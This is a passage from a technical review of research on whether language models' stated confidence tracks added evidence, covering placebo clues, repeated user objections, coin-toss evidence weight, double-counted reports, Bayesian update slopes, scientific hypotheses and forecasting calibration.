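Medical cases gave a similar result for a stronger model. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) revealed patients' information in six steps, from 1% to 100%, and asked for a diagnosis at each step. Accuracy rose steadily, and the plain stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose with it (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 in three sets of cases). This rules out a general fall in confidence as information was added. It does not show that the confidence was at the right level, and two rising series of six averages will often correlate strongly.

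One result on the GRACE questions seems to point the other way. Sung and colleagues found that as clues accumulated, people who knew the answer became more likely to interrupt, whereas models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, became less likely to. However, the researchers counted an interruption when a model's token probabilities passed a threshold, rather than letting the model decide when to interrupt, so the result does not concern stated confidence. They also ignored everything after a player's first interruption, so the later clues came mostly from questions on which the model had been unsure. The same was true of the human players, but they still became more likely to interrupt.

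### Placebo hints

Confidence might rise simply because the conversation gets longer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real clue with an empty one, or placebo, such as a yes to "Does the city contain buildings?" or, in 20Q, to "Is it what it is?" They compared confidence before and after each kind of clue in all 40 combinations of model, measure and game. The change was statistically significant in 27 combinations for real clues and in 18 for placebos.

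The table shows the change in confidence in the current guess, in points, averaged over the four models.

| Measure | 20Q, placebo | 20Q, real clue | GUESS, placebo | GUESS, real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stated confidence | −1.9 | +2.6 | −0.1 | +2.4 |
| Stated after reasoning | −0.7 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +5.7 |
| Self-consistency | +0.8 | +1.7 | −1.8 | +9.8 |
| P(True) | −3.9 | +0.5 | +5.6 | +14.1 |
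| P(Sufficient) | −3.9 | +12.5 | −10.7 | +3.6 |

The two prices were already enough to answer Aggarwal's answerable questions, so the placebos resemble his full panel more closely than the real clues do. Placebos lowered plain stated confidence in five of eight cases and raised it in three. The largest fall was 5.3 points, for Qwen2.5 7B on 20Q. None of these models showed a shift comparable to the small model's, although one empty question is much less padding than a panel of indicators.

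Real clues had a surprisingly weak effect on plain stated confidence, which fell in three of eight cases. Two of these falls were under 1.5 points, but Qwen2.5 7B's confidence on GUESS fell 9.3 points, from 68.9% to 59.6%. The longer prompt does not explain this drop, because a placebo lowered the same model's confidence by only 1.1 points.

There are several reasons not to make too much of this drop. Its p-value is 0.005, and among 40 independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one p-value that low about 18% of the time. The numbers measure confidence in the current guess, and a new clue can give the model good reason to doubt that guess. The model was right on only 13% of turns in GUESS, so the lower figure was probably closer to its real accuracy. Over whole games, its stated confidence tended to rise, with a τ of 27.0.

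Reasoning first made the stated numbers more reliable. They rose after a real clue in all eight cases, by 1.4 to 10.0 points, while placebo clues raised or lowered them by less than five points.

The measures that do not rely on stated numbers had other problems. On GUESS, a placebo raised P(True) by 11.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, while the real clue raised it by 9.7. For Qwen2.5 72B, a placebo raised it by 14.6 points. Self-consistency usually responded well to real clues on GUESS, but on 20Q a placebo raised it more than a real clue did for Qwen2.5 7B.

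P(Sufficient) separated real clues from placebos best, and Zhang and colleagues praise it for penalizing useless hints. But they also say, in describing the test, that a placebo should change nothing. Learning that a city has buildings doesn't make the earlier clues less sufficient, yet for Qwen2.5 7B on GUESS the measure fell from 41.4% to 20.0% after a placebo. For Qwen2.5 72B on the same game, it fell by 11.8 points after a placebo and by 13.0 after a real clue. That model and game also had the study's highest τ for the current guess (83.8), so a measure can rise reliably over a game and still respond wrongly to a particular clue.

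Its calibration is also hard to judge, because the paper reports two different results for what should be the same test. In the main results, Llama 3.1 70B has an InfoECE of 5.3 points on GUESS, compared with 65.5 for plain stated confidence. An appendix lists the first figure as 34.7, which is close to the 8B model's figure in the main results, so the paper may have swapped the two models in one place.

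The layout of the clues also affected stated confidence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the conversation with a short summary of the same clues, accuracy barely changed, but plain stated confidence on GUESS fell from 87.3% to 72.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 80.6% to 87.7% for the 70B model. Both shifts are larger than the average effect of a real clue.

### Longer conversations without new clues

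Conversations also get longer when a user objects. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small models factual questions and replied to their answers with messages such as "Are you certain about that?" They calculated the calibration error (ECE) for each turn, a measure they call ECE@T. The error of the models' stated confidence rose between the first and second turns in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, it rose from 22.0 to 41.7 points.

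Llama 3.1 8B became more overconfident on a measure based on token probabilities, because it often abandoned right answers. Its answer changed from right to wrong in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence increased. A rise in confidence is therefore a good sign only if the new material supports the answer, which τ does not measure. Even true evidence may increase overconfidence when it is incomplete. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) reports that one confirmed fact slightly strengthened the link between confident wording and a rough indicator of wrong answers, from 0.613 to 0.656, before complete evidence weakened it to 0.536.

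Zhang, Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity. In one conversation, the network's estimate for the model's correct answer, that Henry IV was the first Lancastrian king, rose from 0.65 to 0.75 as the model kept its answer through two objections. The estimate dropped to 0.44 when the model switched to a wrong name. The model's internal activity therefore contains useful information about its reliability, but the method doesn't improve the confidence number that the model states.

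Another experiment suggests that the falls in Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence are partly specific to that model. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, gave it 200 trivia questions and varied the user's reply. When the user objected and supplied the correct answer, accuracy rose from about 60% to 84.5%, but average stated confidence fell by 15 points. Confidence fell by 17 points when the user supplied a wrong answer, and by 10 even when the user agreed and asked the model to repeat itself. Tran attributes most of the decline to the extra turn, and did not find a consistent decline in any other family of models. The stated confidence of Microsoft's Phi-4 rose after all four main kinds of reply.

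However, stated confidence could become more informative as it fell. When the user proposed wrong answers, Qwen2.5 7B's average stated confidence fell from 28% to 10%, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

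## Coin-toss records, where the correct probability is known

Probability theory gives the correct level of confidence after any record of coin tosses, whereas nobody can say exactly how confident a model should be after the fourth clue in a guessing game. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such records to measure how much evidence nine models treated a record as containing. The result depended more on how the prompt presented the tosses and worded the question than on the number of tosses.

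Coin questions differ from Aggarwal's answerable questions because the result of the next toss can't be known, although the record determines what probability a model should state. If half the recorded tosses were heads, an answer of 50% is correct and isn't a hedge.

### Two records that both give 50%

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and every value of θ is equally likely at the start. After k heads in n tosses, the ideal prediction for the next toss follows in three steps.

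1. If the chance of heads is θ, the probability of that exact record is θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k).
2. All values of θ started out equal, so by Bayes' rule each one now has a weight proportional to that expression.
3. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average of θ under these weights. That is the integral of θ^(k+1) × (1 − θ)^(n−k) from 0 to 1, divided by the integral of θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k). The integral of θ^x × (1 − θ)^y is x! × y! / (x + y + 1)!, and nearly everything cancels.

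What remains is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives 2/4, and 20 heads in 40 tosses gives 21/42, so both predictions are 50%. If the next toss is heads, the first prediction rises to 3/5, or 60%, and the second only to 22/43, or about 51%. The predictions start equal but have different evidence weights, meaning that new observations move them by different amounts.

To measure this weight, Li and colleagues showed a model an old record followed by m new tosses. They varied the share of heads in the old record (π) and in the new tosses (κ), and fitted a straight line to the model's predictions:

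prediction = c + a × π + S × κ

Here a is how strongly the prediction still follows the old record, S is how strongly it follows the new tosses, and c is a constant. The evidence weight is

w = m × a / S

w is the number of new tosses that would influence the prediction as much as the old record does. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal predictor has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64, the true length of the record. A model with a = 0.6 and S = 0.4 would give the same record the weight of only 24 tosses.

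Because w is a ratio, it cannot measure hedging. A model that moved every prediction halfway towards 50% would halve both a and S, and w would stay the same.

### Listed tosses and summarised counts

The nine models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had between 8 and 397 billion parameters. Each prompt either listed the tosses in order or gave only the totals. Sixteen new tosses followed, of which 25% or 75% were heads. Li and colleagues asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how likely heads was on the next one. An ideal predictor would give the same number every time.

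For the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, the prediction was the average of the numbers the model might write, weighted by their token probabilities. For the three largest models, it was the average of several written answers. Both averages are close to the stated probability a user would see.

The table shows how many tosses a record of 64 counted as.

| Model | Next 100: listed | Next 100: summarised | Next toss: listed | Next toss: summarised |
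|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models gave the same 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they were listed and 9 to 151 when they were summarised. Larger models were no more accurate. Their weights were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest models, compared with 2.1 in the six smaller ones. When asked about the next toss, the largest models gave both forms almost the same weight, but this was at most half the correct weight.

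Li and colleagues ran a more direct test that needs no fitted line. They took listed and summarised records of 64 tosses for which a model's next-toss predictions agreed within two points, and added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the prediction moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary, and in Qwen3-32B it moved about equally far in both cases.

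The number of tosses in a summary often had little effect on the weight models gave it. A summary of 64 tosses should weigh eight times as much as a summary of 8, but in the three smallest models the next-toss weight changed only by a factor of 0.8 to 1.7. Some large models ignored the new tosses in some of their answers. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the summary's proportion in 74% of its answers, so its weight of 100 is an average over those answers and the ones that used the new tosses.

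Li and colleagues think that the models estimate afresh from the text each time they answer, without keeping a running count. To test this, they stopped Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 of 64 tosses when it made its prediction, although it had already processed them. The influence of the record on the prediction fell to 34% of its former value, and its evidence weight to 29%. These results fit the explanation but don't rule out that the model also stores some information about the amount of evidence.

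Before any new tosses arrive, an ideal prediction follows a longer record more closely, with a slope of 0.80 for 8 tosses and 0.97 for 64. But when Li and colleagues asked about the next 100 tosses, the slope for listed records fell from 0.12 to 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.42 to 0.20 in Qwen3-8B. This decline resembles the change in Aggarwal's small model. Longer records made both models' predictions less informative, and Llama's seem to have stayed near 50% whatever the record contained. Neither model showed the decline when asked about the next toss instead.

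Llama retained the information. The token probability it gave to heads as the next item in the list followed the 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) describes a similar gap in games with hidden information, where estimates decoded from a model's internal activity were more accurate than its verbal reports in four of five tests.

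### Writing out the counts first

The differences between listed and summarised tosses almost disappeared when models could reason before answering. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B with the next-toss question. Without reasoning, 64 tosses counted as 17 to 30 when listed and 16 to 107 when summarised. With reasoning, they counted as 58 to 67 in either form.

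In nearly every case, the models' written reasoning listed the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total, so each old toss had the same weight as each new one.

The models' main weakness was counting the tosses. After a list of 64 tosses, 64–79% of the answers matched the true counts, compared with 94–99% after a summary. When a miscount led to a different answer than the true count, the models nearly always gave the answer based on the miscount (179 of 183 cases for Qwen3.8-27B and 33 of 38 for Qwen3-32B). Qwen3-32B once counted 26 heads in a record that had 27. It computed 27/66 and answered 41%, but the true count would have given 42%.

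Counting the heads in a list of 64 tosses, without further reasoning, had mixed effects. It raised Qwen3-8B's slope for the next 100 tosses from 0.20 to 0.96. But it lowered Qwen3.8-27B's slope from 0.97 to 0.68, because that model counted correctly only 7% of the time.

Newer proprietary models came closer to the correct weight. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 64, whether they were listed or summarised, while GPT-6 Sol gave them the weight of 67 to 72 when listed and 39 to 49 when summarised. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave them the weight of 66 in both forms. The nine open models' failure to improve with size therefore does not generalise to all language models. The companies do not publish enough about these three models to explain why they did better.

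### Counting the same evidence twice

Separate tosses of a coin are independent, so their evidence can be added up. Reports from a single source may all repeat the same mistake, and a reader who treats them as independent counts the same evidence more than once. A report that is right 65% of the time should raise a 50% prior to 65%. Three such reports that agree should raise it to about 86% if they are independent, but only to 65% if they are copies of one report.

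*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this with 2,976 invented cases. In each case, two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. The prompt gave the prior, the reliability of the reports, the source of each report and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Together, these determine the correct probability exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as 3, 1.70, 1.27 or 1 independent reports, from the weakest dependence to the strongest.

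At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a probability within 0.1 points of the correct one in all but one or two of the 2,976 cases. Two smaller models with reasoning switched off erred in opposite directions.

When the three reports were certain to agree, they should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports. By itself, this double counting would raise a 50% prior to about 86% instead of 65%.

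GPT-6 Luna's answers moved only about 28% as far from the prior as the evidence justified, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no). Its most common answer was the prior itself, which it gave in 1,578 of 2,972 valid replies. Repeating the prior was sometimes right, because the two sources could cancel out. When the prior was 50% and the sources did not cancel out, repeating it was very close to hedging.

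Here too, writing out the steps seems to have helped. In an exploratory follow-up, Shao and colleagues told the models not to show their reasoning. Haiku's replies shrank from an average of 189 tokens to 15, and the number within 0.1 points of the correct probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The runs took place at different times, so the instruction may not be the only cause of the drop.

A simple remedy for double counting is to tell the model to use only the first report from each source. Whether this helps depends on the model and the evidence. Haiku's error, measured as the average squared distance from the correct probability, fell from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were copies but rose from 0.014 to 0.043 when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, which raised their error on independent reports from almost zero to 0.044.

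Models can also double count evidence because of how a prompt divides its text. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four open models 160 words of evidence for one side of a disputed question. They kept the words and their order fixed and changed only the number of records the text was split into. They used token probabilities to calculate how likely each model was to give the supported answer instead of its opposite.

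Splitting one source's text into four records raised that probability by 10 to 33 points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The models therefore gave more weight to evidence that looked like several items, whether or not it came from several sources.

Part of the effect probably came from the labels and punctuation of the extra records. Liu and colleagues ran a stricter version in which every prompt had six records and was the same length, and they changed only whether the text filled one record or four. The effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, but it was positive in all 16 comparisons and clearly above zero in 12.

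The direction of the effect was less reliable in another test, which used invented reports about pairs of products. Spreading independent reports over four records raised Qwen3-8B's probability for the supported answer by 41 points with the text in one order but lowered it by 50 points with the order reversed, so more records are not always more convincing.

Layout mattered much less in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Grouping the six reports under source headings, instead of listing them in order of arrival, changed the average squared error of the four models by less than 0.002. The prompts stated how the reports depended on each other, whereas a reader of Liu and colleagues' records had to judge this from the text. Shao and colleagues also used newer models. Either difference could explain the smaller effect.

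Together with the coin experiments, these results show that the form of evidence can change a model's answer even when the amount of evidence stays the same. This may matter for Aggarwal's small model, because a market panel also differs in form from two prices.

### Updating too little

Older models have also made small updates like Luna's. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters. These models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants.

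In one example, the text says that the speaker prefers reading social observers, and the model must complete "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. Imran and colleagues made three measurements, all from token probabilities:

- the prior odds, from how likely the model was to write each name without the evidence
- the likelihood ratio, from how likely it was to write the evidence after each name
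- the posterior odds, from how likely it was to write each name after the evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds should equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The change in log odds should therefore equal the log of the likelihood ratio, and a plot of actual against expected changes should have a slope of 1. Over 6,460 combinations, the slope was below 1 for every model, ranging from 0.295 to 0.482 in the ten models whose slopes the paper lists.

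If two authors start out equally likely and the evidence is nine times as likely for one of them, Bayes' rule gives that author a probability of 90%. A model with a slope of 0.4 multiplies the odds by only 9^0.4, or about 2.4, and gives that author 71%.

Larger models generally did better. The correlation between expected and actual changes was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues do not settle on a cause for the small updates, but suggest that it may be related to the evidence sentences being much less likely as text than the names. Measurement error could also have contributed, since random errors in the expected changes would flatten the slope even for a model that followed Bayes' rule.

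Some models update too much. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. It showed each model 100 coin tosses, one at a time, and compared the model's token probability of heads with the ideal prediction after each toss. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far from it. For a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, the ideal prediction settles near 25%, but the larger models' predictions kept moving towards zero.

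Here too, the form of the evidence affected some of the smaller models, which gave visibly different predictions when the same tosses arrived in one prompt instead of one per turn. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) had earlier used the same kind of ideal predictor. According to Samanta and colleagues' summary, models came close to the correct probability after enough tosses, and most of the remaining error came from the models' starting assumptions.

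Updating too little also differs from what Aggarwal reported. A model with a slope of 0.4 stays closer to 50% than it should, but each further clue for the same answer still moves it away from 50%. Irrelevant material would not change its answer, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged whatever the slope. Aggarwal's small model gave more answers of exactly 50% after the prompt had already settled the question, and small updates alone cannot produce that. None of these experiments asked a yes-or-no question that the prompt had already settled and then counted how often the model answered 50%, so none tested that situation directly.

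## Scientific findings, supporting passages and news: where confidence usually rises

Language models do not generally hedge more when given more evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed seven models biological hypotheses and up to 16 experimental results. In all three fields tested, every model gave the truth a higher average probability with 16 results than with none. Results were mostly similar in experiments with text passages, although irrelevant passages sometimes lowered confidence. Forecasting models were often more cautious than a prediction market about almost certain outcomes, but such caution can be reasonable.

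### Sixteen experimental results, one at a time

The hypotheses came from three kinds of real data:

- **Drug effects:** a drug raises (or lowers) the activity of a gene in a particular line of cancer cells.
- **Gene dependency:** a particular line of cancer cells needs a gene in order to grow.
- **Genetic associations:** a genetic variant influences a trait in a stated direction.

For each hypothesis, Igoe and colleagues held back the experiment that tested it directly and used its result as the correct answer. They chose the hypotheses so that half were true. The models saw results from other experiments in random order, such as the effect of the same drug on the same gene in different cells. In the drug data, more than a third of the results came from unrelated experiments, and 88% of all the results were inconclusive. Unlike Aggarwal's two prices, the results did not contain the answer,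 so even a perfect reasoner would have remained unsure.

To measure the effect of each result, the researchers took 256 hypotheses per field and asked about each one 17 times, with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 16 results. Each prompt repeated the results from the one before and added one more. If p is the probability before the new result and q is the probability after it, the weight of that result is

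w = 10 × log₁₀( [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] )

The unit is the deciban. A result that moves a model from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5 and has a weight of about 1.8 decibans. The same weight would move a model from 90% to about 93%. (In the coin experiments, evidence weight described a whole record of tosses, whereas here it describes a single new result.)

The seven models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, the open model Qwen3-30B with and without reasoning, and three versions of Qwen3-30B that the researchers had trained on similar hypotheses and named Ibis0. Six wrote their probabilities as text. The seventh, the Ibis0 classifier, calculated its probability with an added output layer, so its results don't measure stated probabilities.

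Seven models tested in three fields gave 21 curves. The average probability the models gave the truth was higher after 16 results than before the first in all 21, and the increase was clearly above zero in 19. The two exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on gene dependency, where the increases were small compared with their uncertainty.

This average is a useful test for hedging. Let Y be the average probability that a model gives to true hypotheses, and N the average that it gives to false ones. Because half of the hypotheses are true, the average probability of the truth is

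½ × Y + ½ × (1 − N) = ½ + (Y − N) / 2

If every answer moved closer to 50%, Y and N would move closer together and the average would fall. For example, a Y of 60% and an N of 40% give an average of 60%, but moving both halfway to 50% reduces it to 55%. Because the averages rose, any drift towards 50% must have been too small to cancel what the models gained from the evidence.

These results do not rule out hedging on one kind of answer. Y could fall while the average rises if N falls further. In Aggarwal's small model, the hedging appeared on questions whose answer was yes. The comparison also uses only the ends of each curve, so the average may have dipped in between.

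Individual updates mostly went in sensible directions. On average, supporting results raised every model's probability for a hypothesis, and contrary results lowered it. The genetic associations included no contrary results. Inconclusive results, the closest thing in this experiment to Aggarwal's extra indicators, had little effect on most models.

### Large updates and a poor score

Qwen3 without reasoning responded most to the evidence. Over the 16 results, its answers moved an average of 4.4 decibans towards the truth, compared with 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Starting from 50%, those shifts would give about 73% and 58%. Yet Qwen3's Brier score was 0.334, the worst of the seven and much worse than the 0.250 it would have got by always answering 50%.

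A model can move towards the truth on average and still score badly if its updates are too large. Suppose two models start at 50% and see a clue that points to the right answer 60% of the time. Depending on the clue, one model moves to 90% or 10%, and the other to 60% or 40%.

| | Moves to 90% or 10% | Moves to 60% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the truth | 1.9 decibans | 0.35 decibans |
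| Average probability of the truth | 58% | 52% |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The model with the large updates scores better on the first two measures. But when the clue is misleading, it assigns the truth a probability of only 10%, which the Brier score penalises heavily.

Igoe and colleagues tested whether the real updates were too large in a similar way:

1. They grouped together updates that started from similar probabilities, so that a model's initial opinion would not affect the result.
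2. They sorted the updates into five groups, from the most negative to the most positive.
3. For each group, they calculated the odds that the hypothesis was true and compared them with the odds after updates close to zero.
4. They plotted this ratio of odds against the average size of the update, both in decibans, and measured the slope, β.

If the updates are the right size, β is 1. For Qwen3 without reasoning it was 0.13, which means that its updates were about eight times too large. When the model raised its odds tenfold, the hypothesis had only about 1.35 times the odds of being true. (A slope below 1 had the opposite meaning in Imran and colleagues' experiment, where it showed that updates were too small.)

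All seven models had a β below 1, but the β of 0.89 for the version of Ibis0 that states a probability without reasoning was not clearly different from 1. The figures for models that write their probabilities probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers sampled only one answer per prompt, with some randomness. Part of each apparent update was therefore noise unrelated to the evidence.

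Besides large updates, probabilities that were generally too low also led to poor scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had this problem and scored 0.288 and 0.277, also worse than always answering 50%, although both ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well (AUROC of 0.74 and 0.75). Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but it differs from hedging because a model that gives 20% to hypotheses that turn out to be true half the time has moved too far from 50%.

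Low probabilities may be reasonable outside the test. About 9% of the original drug measurements were significant, and cells depended on the gene in 9.7% of the gene-dependency data. The researchers raised the share of true hypotheses to half when they built the test. When they told models to start from a 50% probability, calibration improved modestly but discrimination got worse.

### Removing evidence and adding irrelevant text

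*StartLux-Decision* tested the reverse by removing evidence. It used claims that need several sentences to support them, and questions whose answers depend on more than one paragraph. Deleting one supporting sentence or paragraph lowered the probability of the supported answer in 90–97% of cases. The average fall ranged from 29 to 61 percentage points.

They also added an irrelevant sentence to the claims and removed an unhelpful paragraph from the questions. Each change moved the probability by less than 1.5 points on average. These specially trained models could therefore distinguish useful evidence from padding, at least in small amounts. However, an average near zero could still hide rises and falls that cancel out. The researchers took the probabilities from the tokens for the answer options, with reasoning switched off, so the test did not directly measure stated probabilities.

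Kim and colleagues did ask for stated confidence, though only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Besides the irrelevant passages described earlier, they tried four other kinds of evidence:

- **Supporting:** the original passage, which helps to answer the question.
- **Incomplete:** about half of the sentences from that passage.
- **Conflicting:** a version in which every sentence contradicts the original.
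- **Mixed:** the full original passage, followed by contradictions of about half its sentences.

The table shows average confidence and accuracy on science questions.

| Evidence | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| Supporting | 94% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| Incomplete | 93% | 77% | 95% | 82% |
| Mixed | 95% | 85% | 98% | 91% |
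| Conflicting | 83% | 57% | 88% | 68% |
| Irrelevant | 71% | 53% | 86% | 70% |

Supporting and mixed passages raised confidence in all six combinations of model and question set. Incomplete passages raised it in every combination except GPT-4o on trivia questions, where it fell by less than a point.

The mixed passages are a demanding test, because a cautious model might report lower confidence when given both a statement and its opposite. Neither model did, and their accuracy also stayed close to what it was with the supporting passage alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models gave more weight to the correct sentences. Adding more contradictions had little effect as long as the prompt contained enough of the original sentences.

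Conflicting passages lowered confidence in five of the six combinations, but often by less than they lowered accuracy. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74% to 93% after it read a wrong explanation, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The models also stated higher confidence when an answer came from a reputable source than when it came from an anonymous post, although they were more accurate with the anonymous posts.

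Irrelevant passages caused the largest falls in confidence on the science questions. These passages came from other questions in the same set, so Kim and colleagues suspected that the effect depended on how similar the passage was to the question. When they used material from a different field instead, such as worked maths problems for the science questions, confidence and accuracy stayed closer to their levels without any passage. Aggarwal's extra indicators described the same asset as the question, so they resemble the more distracting kind of passage. This might help explain the small model's behavior, but Kim and colleagues measured confidence in a chosen answer, and a fall in that confidence does not necessarily mean a move towards 50% on a yes-or-no question.

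### Matching confidence to the chance of success

To judge whether a change in confidence is right, we need to know how often the model succeeds with each set of evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measured this for four models on medical cases and on questions that require three facts from Wikipedia. They also developed a training method, SuffiCE, that makes a model's confidence follow its success rate.

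They use the term "evidence state" for a question together with the evidence shown. Their method has four steps:

1. Take one question and create several evidence states, such as a patient's history alone, the history with an X-ray, and the full record.
2. Have the model answer ten times from each state. The share of correct answers is the success rate for that state.
3. In a separate prompt, ask the same model to write one letter if the evidence is enough for a correct answer and another letter if it needs more. The confidence is the token probability of the first letter, as a share of the total for both.
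4. Train a copy of the model until this confidence matches the success rate as closely as possible.

The success rate depends on the model as well as the evidence, because a model may have learned a fact in training that isn't in the prompt.

Li and colleagues want confidence to be calibrated in the ordinary sense and, when the evidence for a question changes, to change by the same amount as the success rate. They call these two conditions together evidence-state calibration. A model can meet the first condition without the second. Suppose it succeeds 10% of the time with part of the evidence and 90% with all of it. If it is 50% confident in both states, it is calibrated on average, because its average success rate is also 50%, but its confidence is off by 40 percentage points in each state.

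They prove that the average squared error of the confidence is the sum of two parts:

total error = error in each question's average confidence + error in how confidence differs between its states

In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.4², or 0.16. A model that ignores its evidence can eliminate the first part, but it can eliminate the second only if the evidence makes no difference to its success.

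Before training, the model's confidence rose with each useful paragraph, even if it still could not answer the question. One question was who became arbitrator on the appointment of the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. Answering it takes three steps: the religion is Islam, the convert was Ali, and Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari. On questions of this type, the untrained model's confidence averaged 71% when it had only the paragraphs for the first two steps, but it answered correctly 6% of the time. After training, its confidence with the same paragraphs was 16%, and it rose only when the paragraph for the third step was added. Each of these prompts contained three paragraphs, including unhelpful ones where needed, so the model could not use the number of paragraphs as a clue.

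A case of Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder present from birth, shows what happens after evidence has settled the question. The figures are for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and physical examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |
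| All four | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The biopsy identifies the disease, so the physical examination adds no necessary information. Adding it did not change the model's confidence, either before or after training. Aggarwal's small model should have responded to the extra indicators in the same way. However, the biopsy example is only one case, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

For comparison, Li and colleagues also asked the untrained models to state the probability that they could answer correctly, and correlated changes in this number with changes in the success rate as evidence increased. Across the three question sets, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.41 for Kimi K2.6, the largest model, and between 0.10 and 0.29 for Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, so stated confidence followed the evidence only loosely. After SuffiCE training, the correlation for the token-based confidence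 was between 0.46 and 0.63 in these two models. The correlation is unaffected by any rise or fall that is the same for all questions, so it cannot show whether stated confidence generally went up.

With the same prompt, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three question sets, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. If models given the same evidence can err in opposite directions, a shift in one small model's confidence is weak evidence about the others.

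### Caution about near-certain events

Forecasting is the main case here in which models gave probabilities closer to 50% than another source did. For *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built Prophet Arena to test how well models forecast events on the prediction market Kalshi. Traders there buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 95 cents implies a probability of about 95%. Each model received news reports and the current market prices.

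The models mostly stayed close to the market but often gave lower probabilities to outcomes priced as almost certain. Llama 4 Scout was especially unlikely to give probabilities near 100%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave higher probabilities than the market when the price implied 50–60%, but it also tended to give lower ones when the price was near 100%.

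Yang and colleagues attribute this caution to the news reports. But they compared forecasts made with news to market prices, not to the same models' forecasts without news, so their comparison doesn't show that the news caused the caution. In a separate test, forecasts were most accurate on average when the models had both news and prices, and only slightly less accurate with prices alone.

The comparison also includes only outcomes that happened, which makes caution look worse than it is. Suppose 100 contracts cost 95 cents each, and 90 of the events happen. A forecaster who says 90% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0900, slightly better than the market's 0.0925. But if we look only at the 90 events that happened, the forecaster seems too cautious on every one.

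The overall results suggest that caution did little harm to the best models' forecasts. Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, against the market's 0.069. Its Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, a difference well within the uncertainty. Llama 4 Scout's calibration error of 0.060 was also lower than the market's, but its Brier score was clearly worse, at 0.219. Its forecasts were reasonably reliable on average, but they were probably less good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. These figures cover all forecasts, so they don't show whether the market or the models were right about the near-certain ones.

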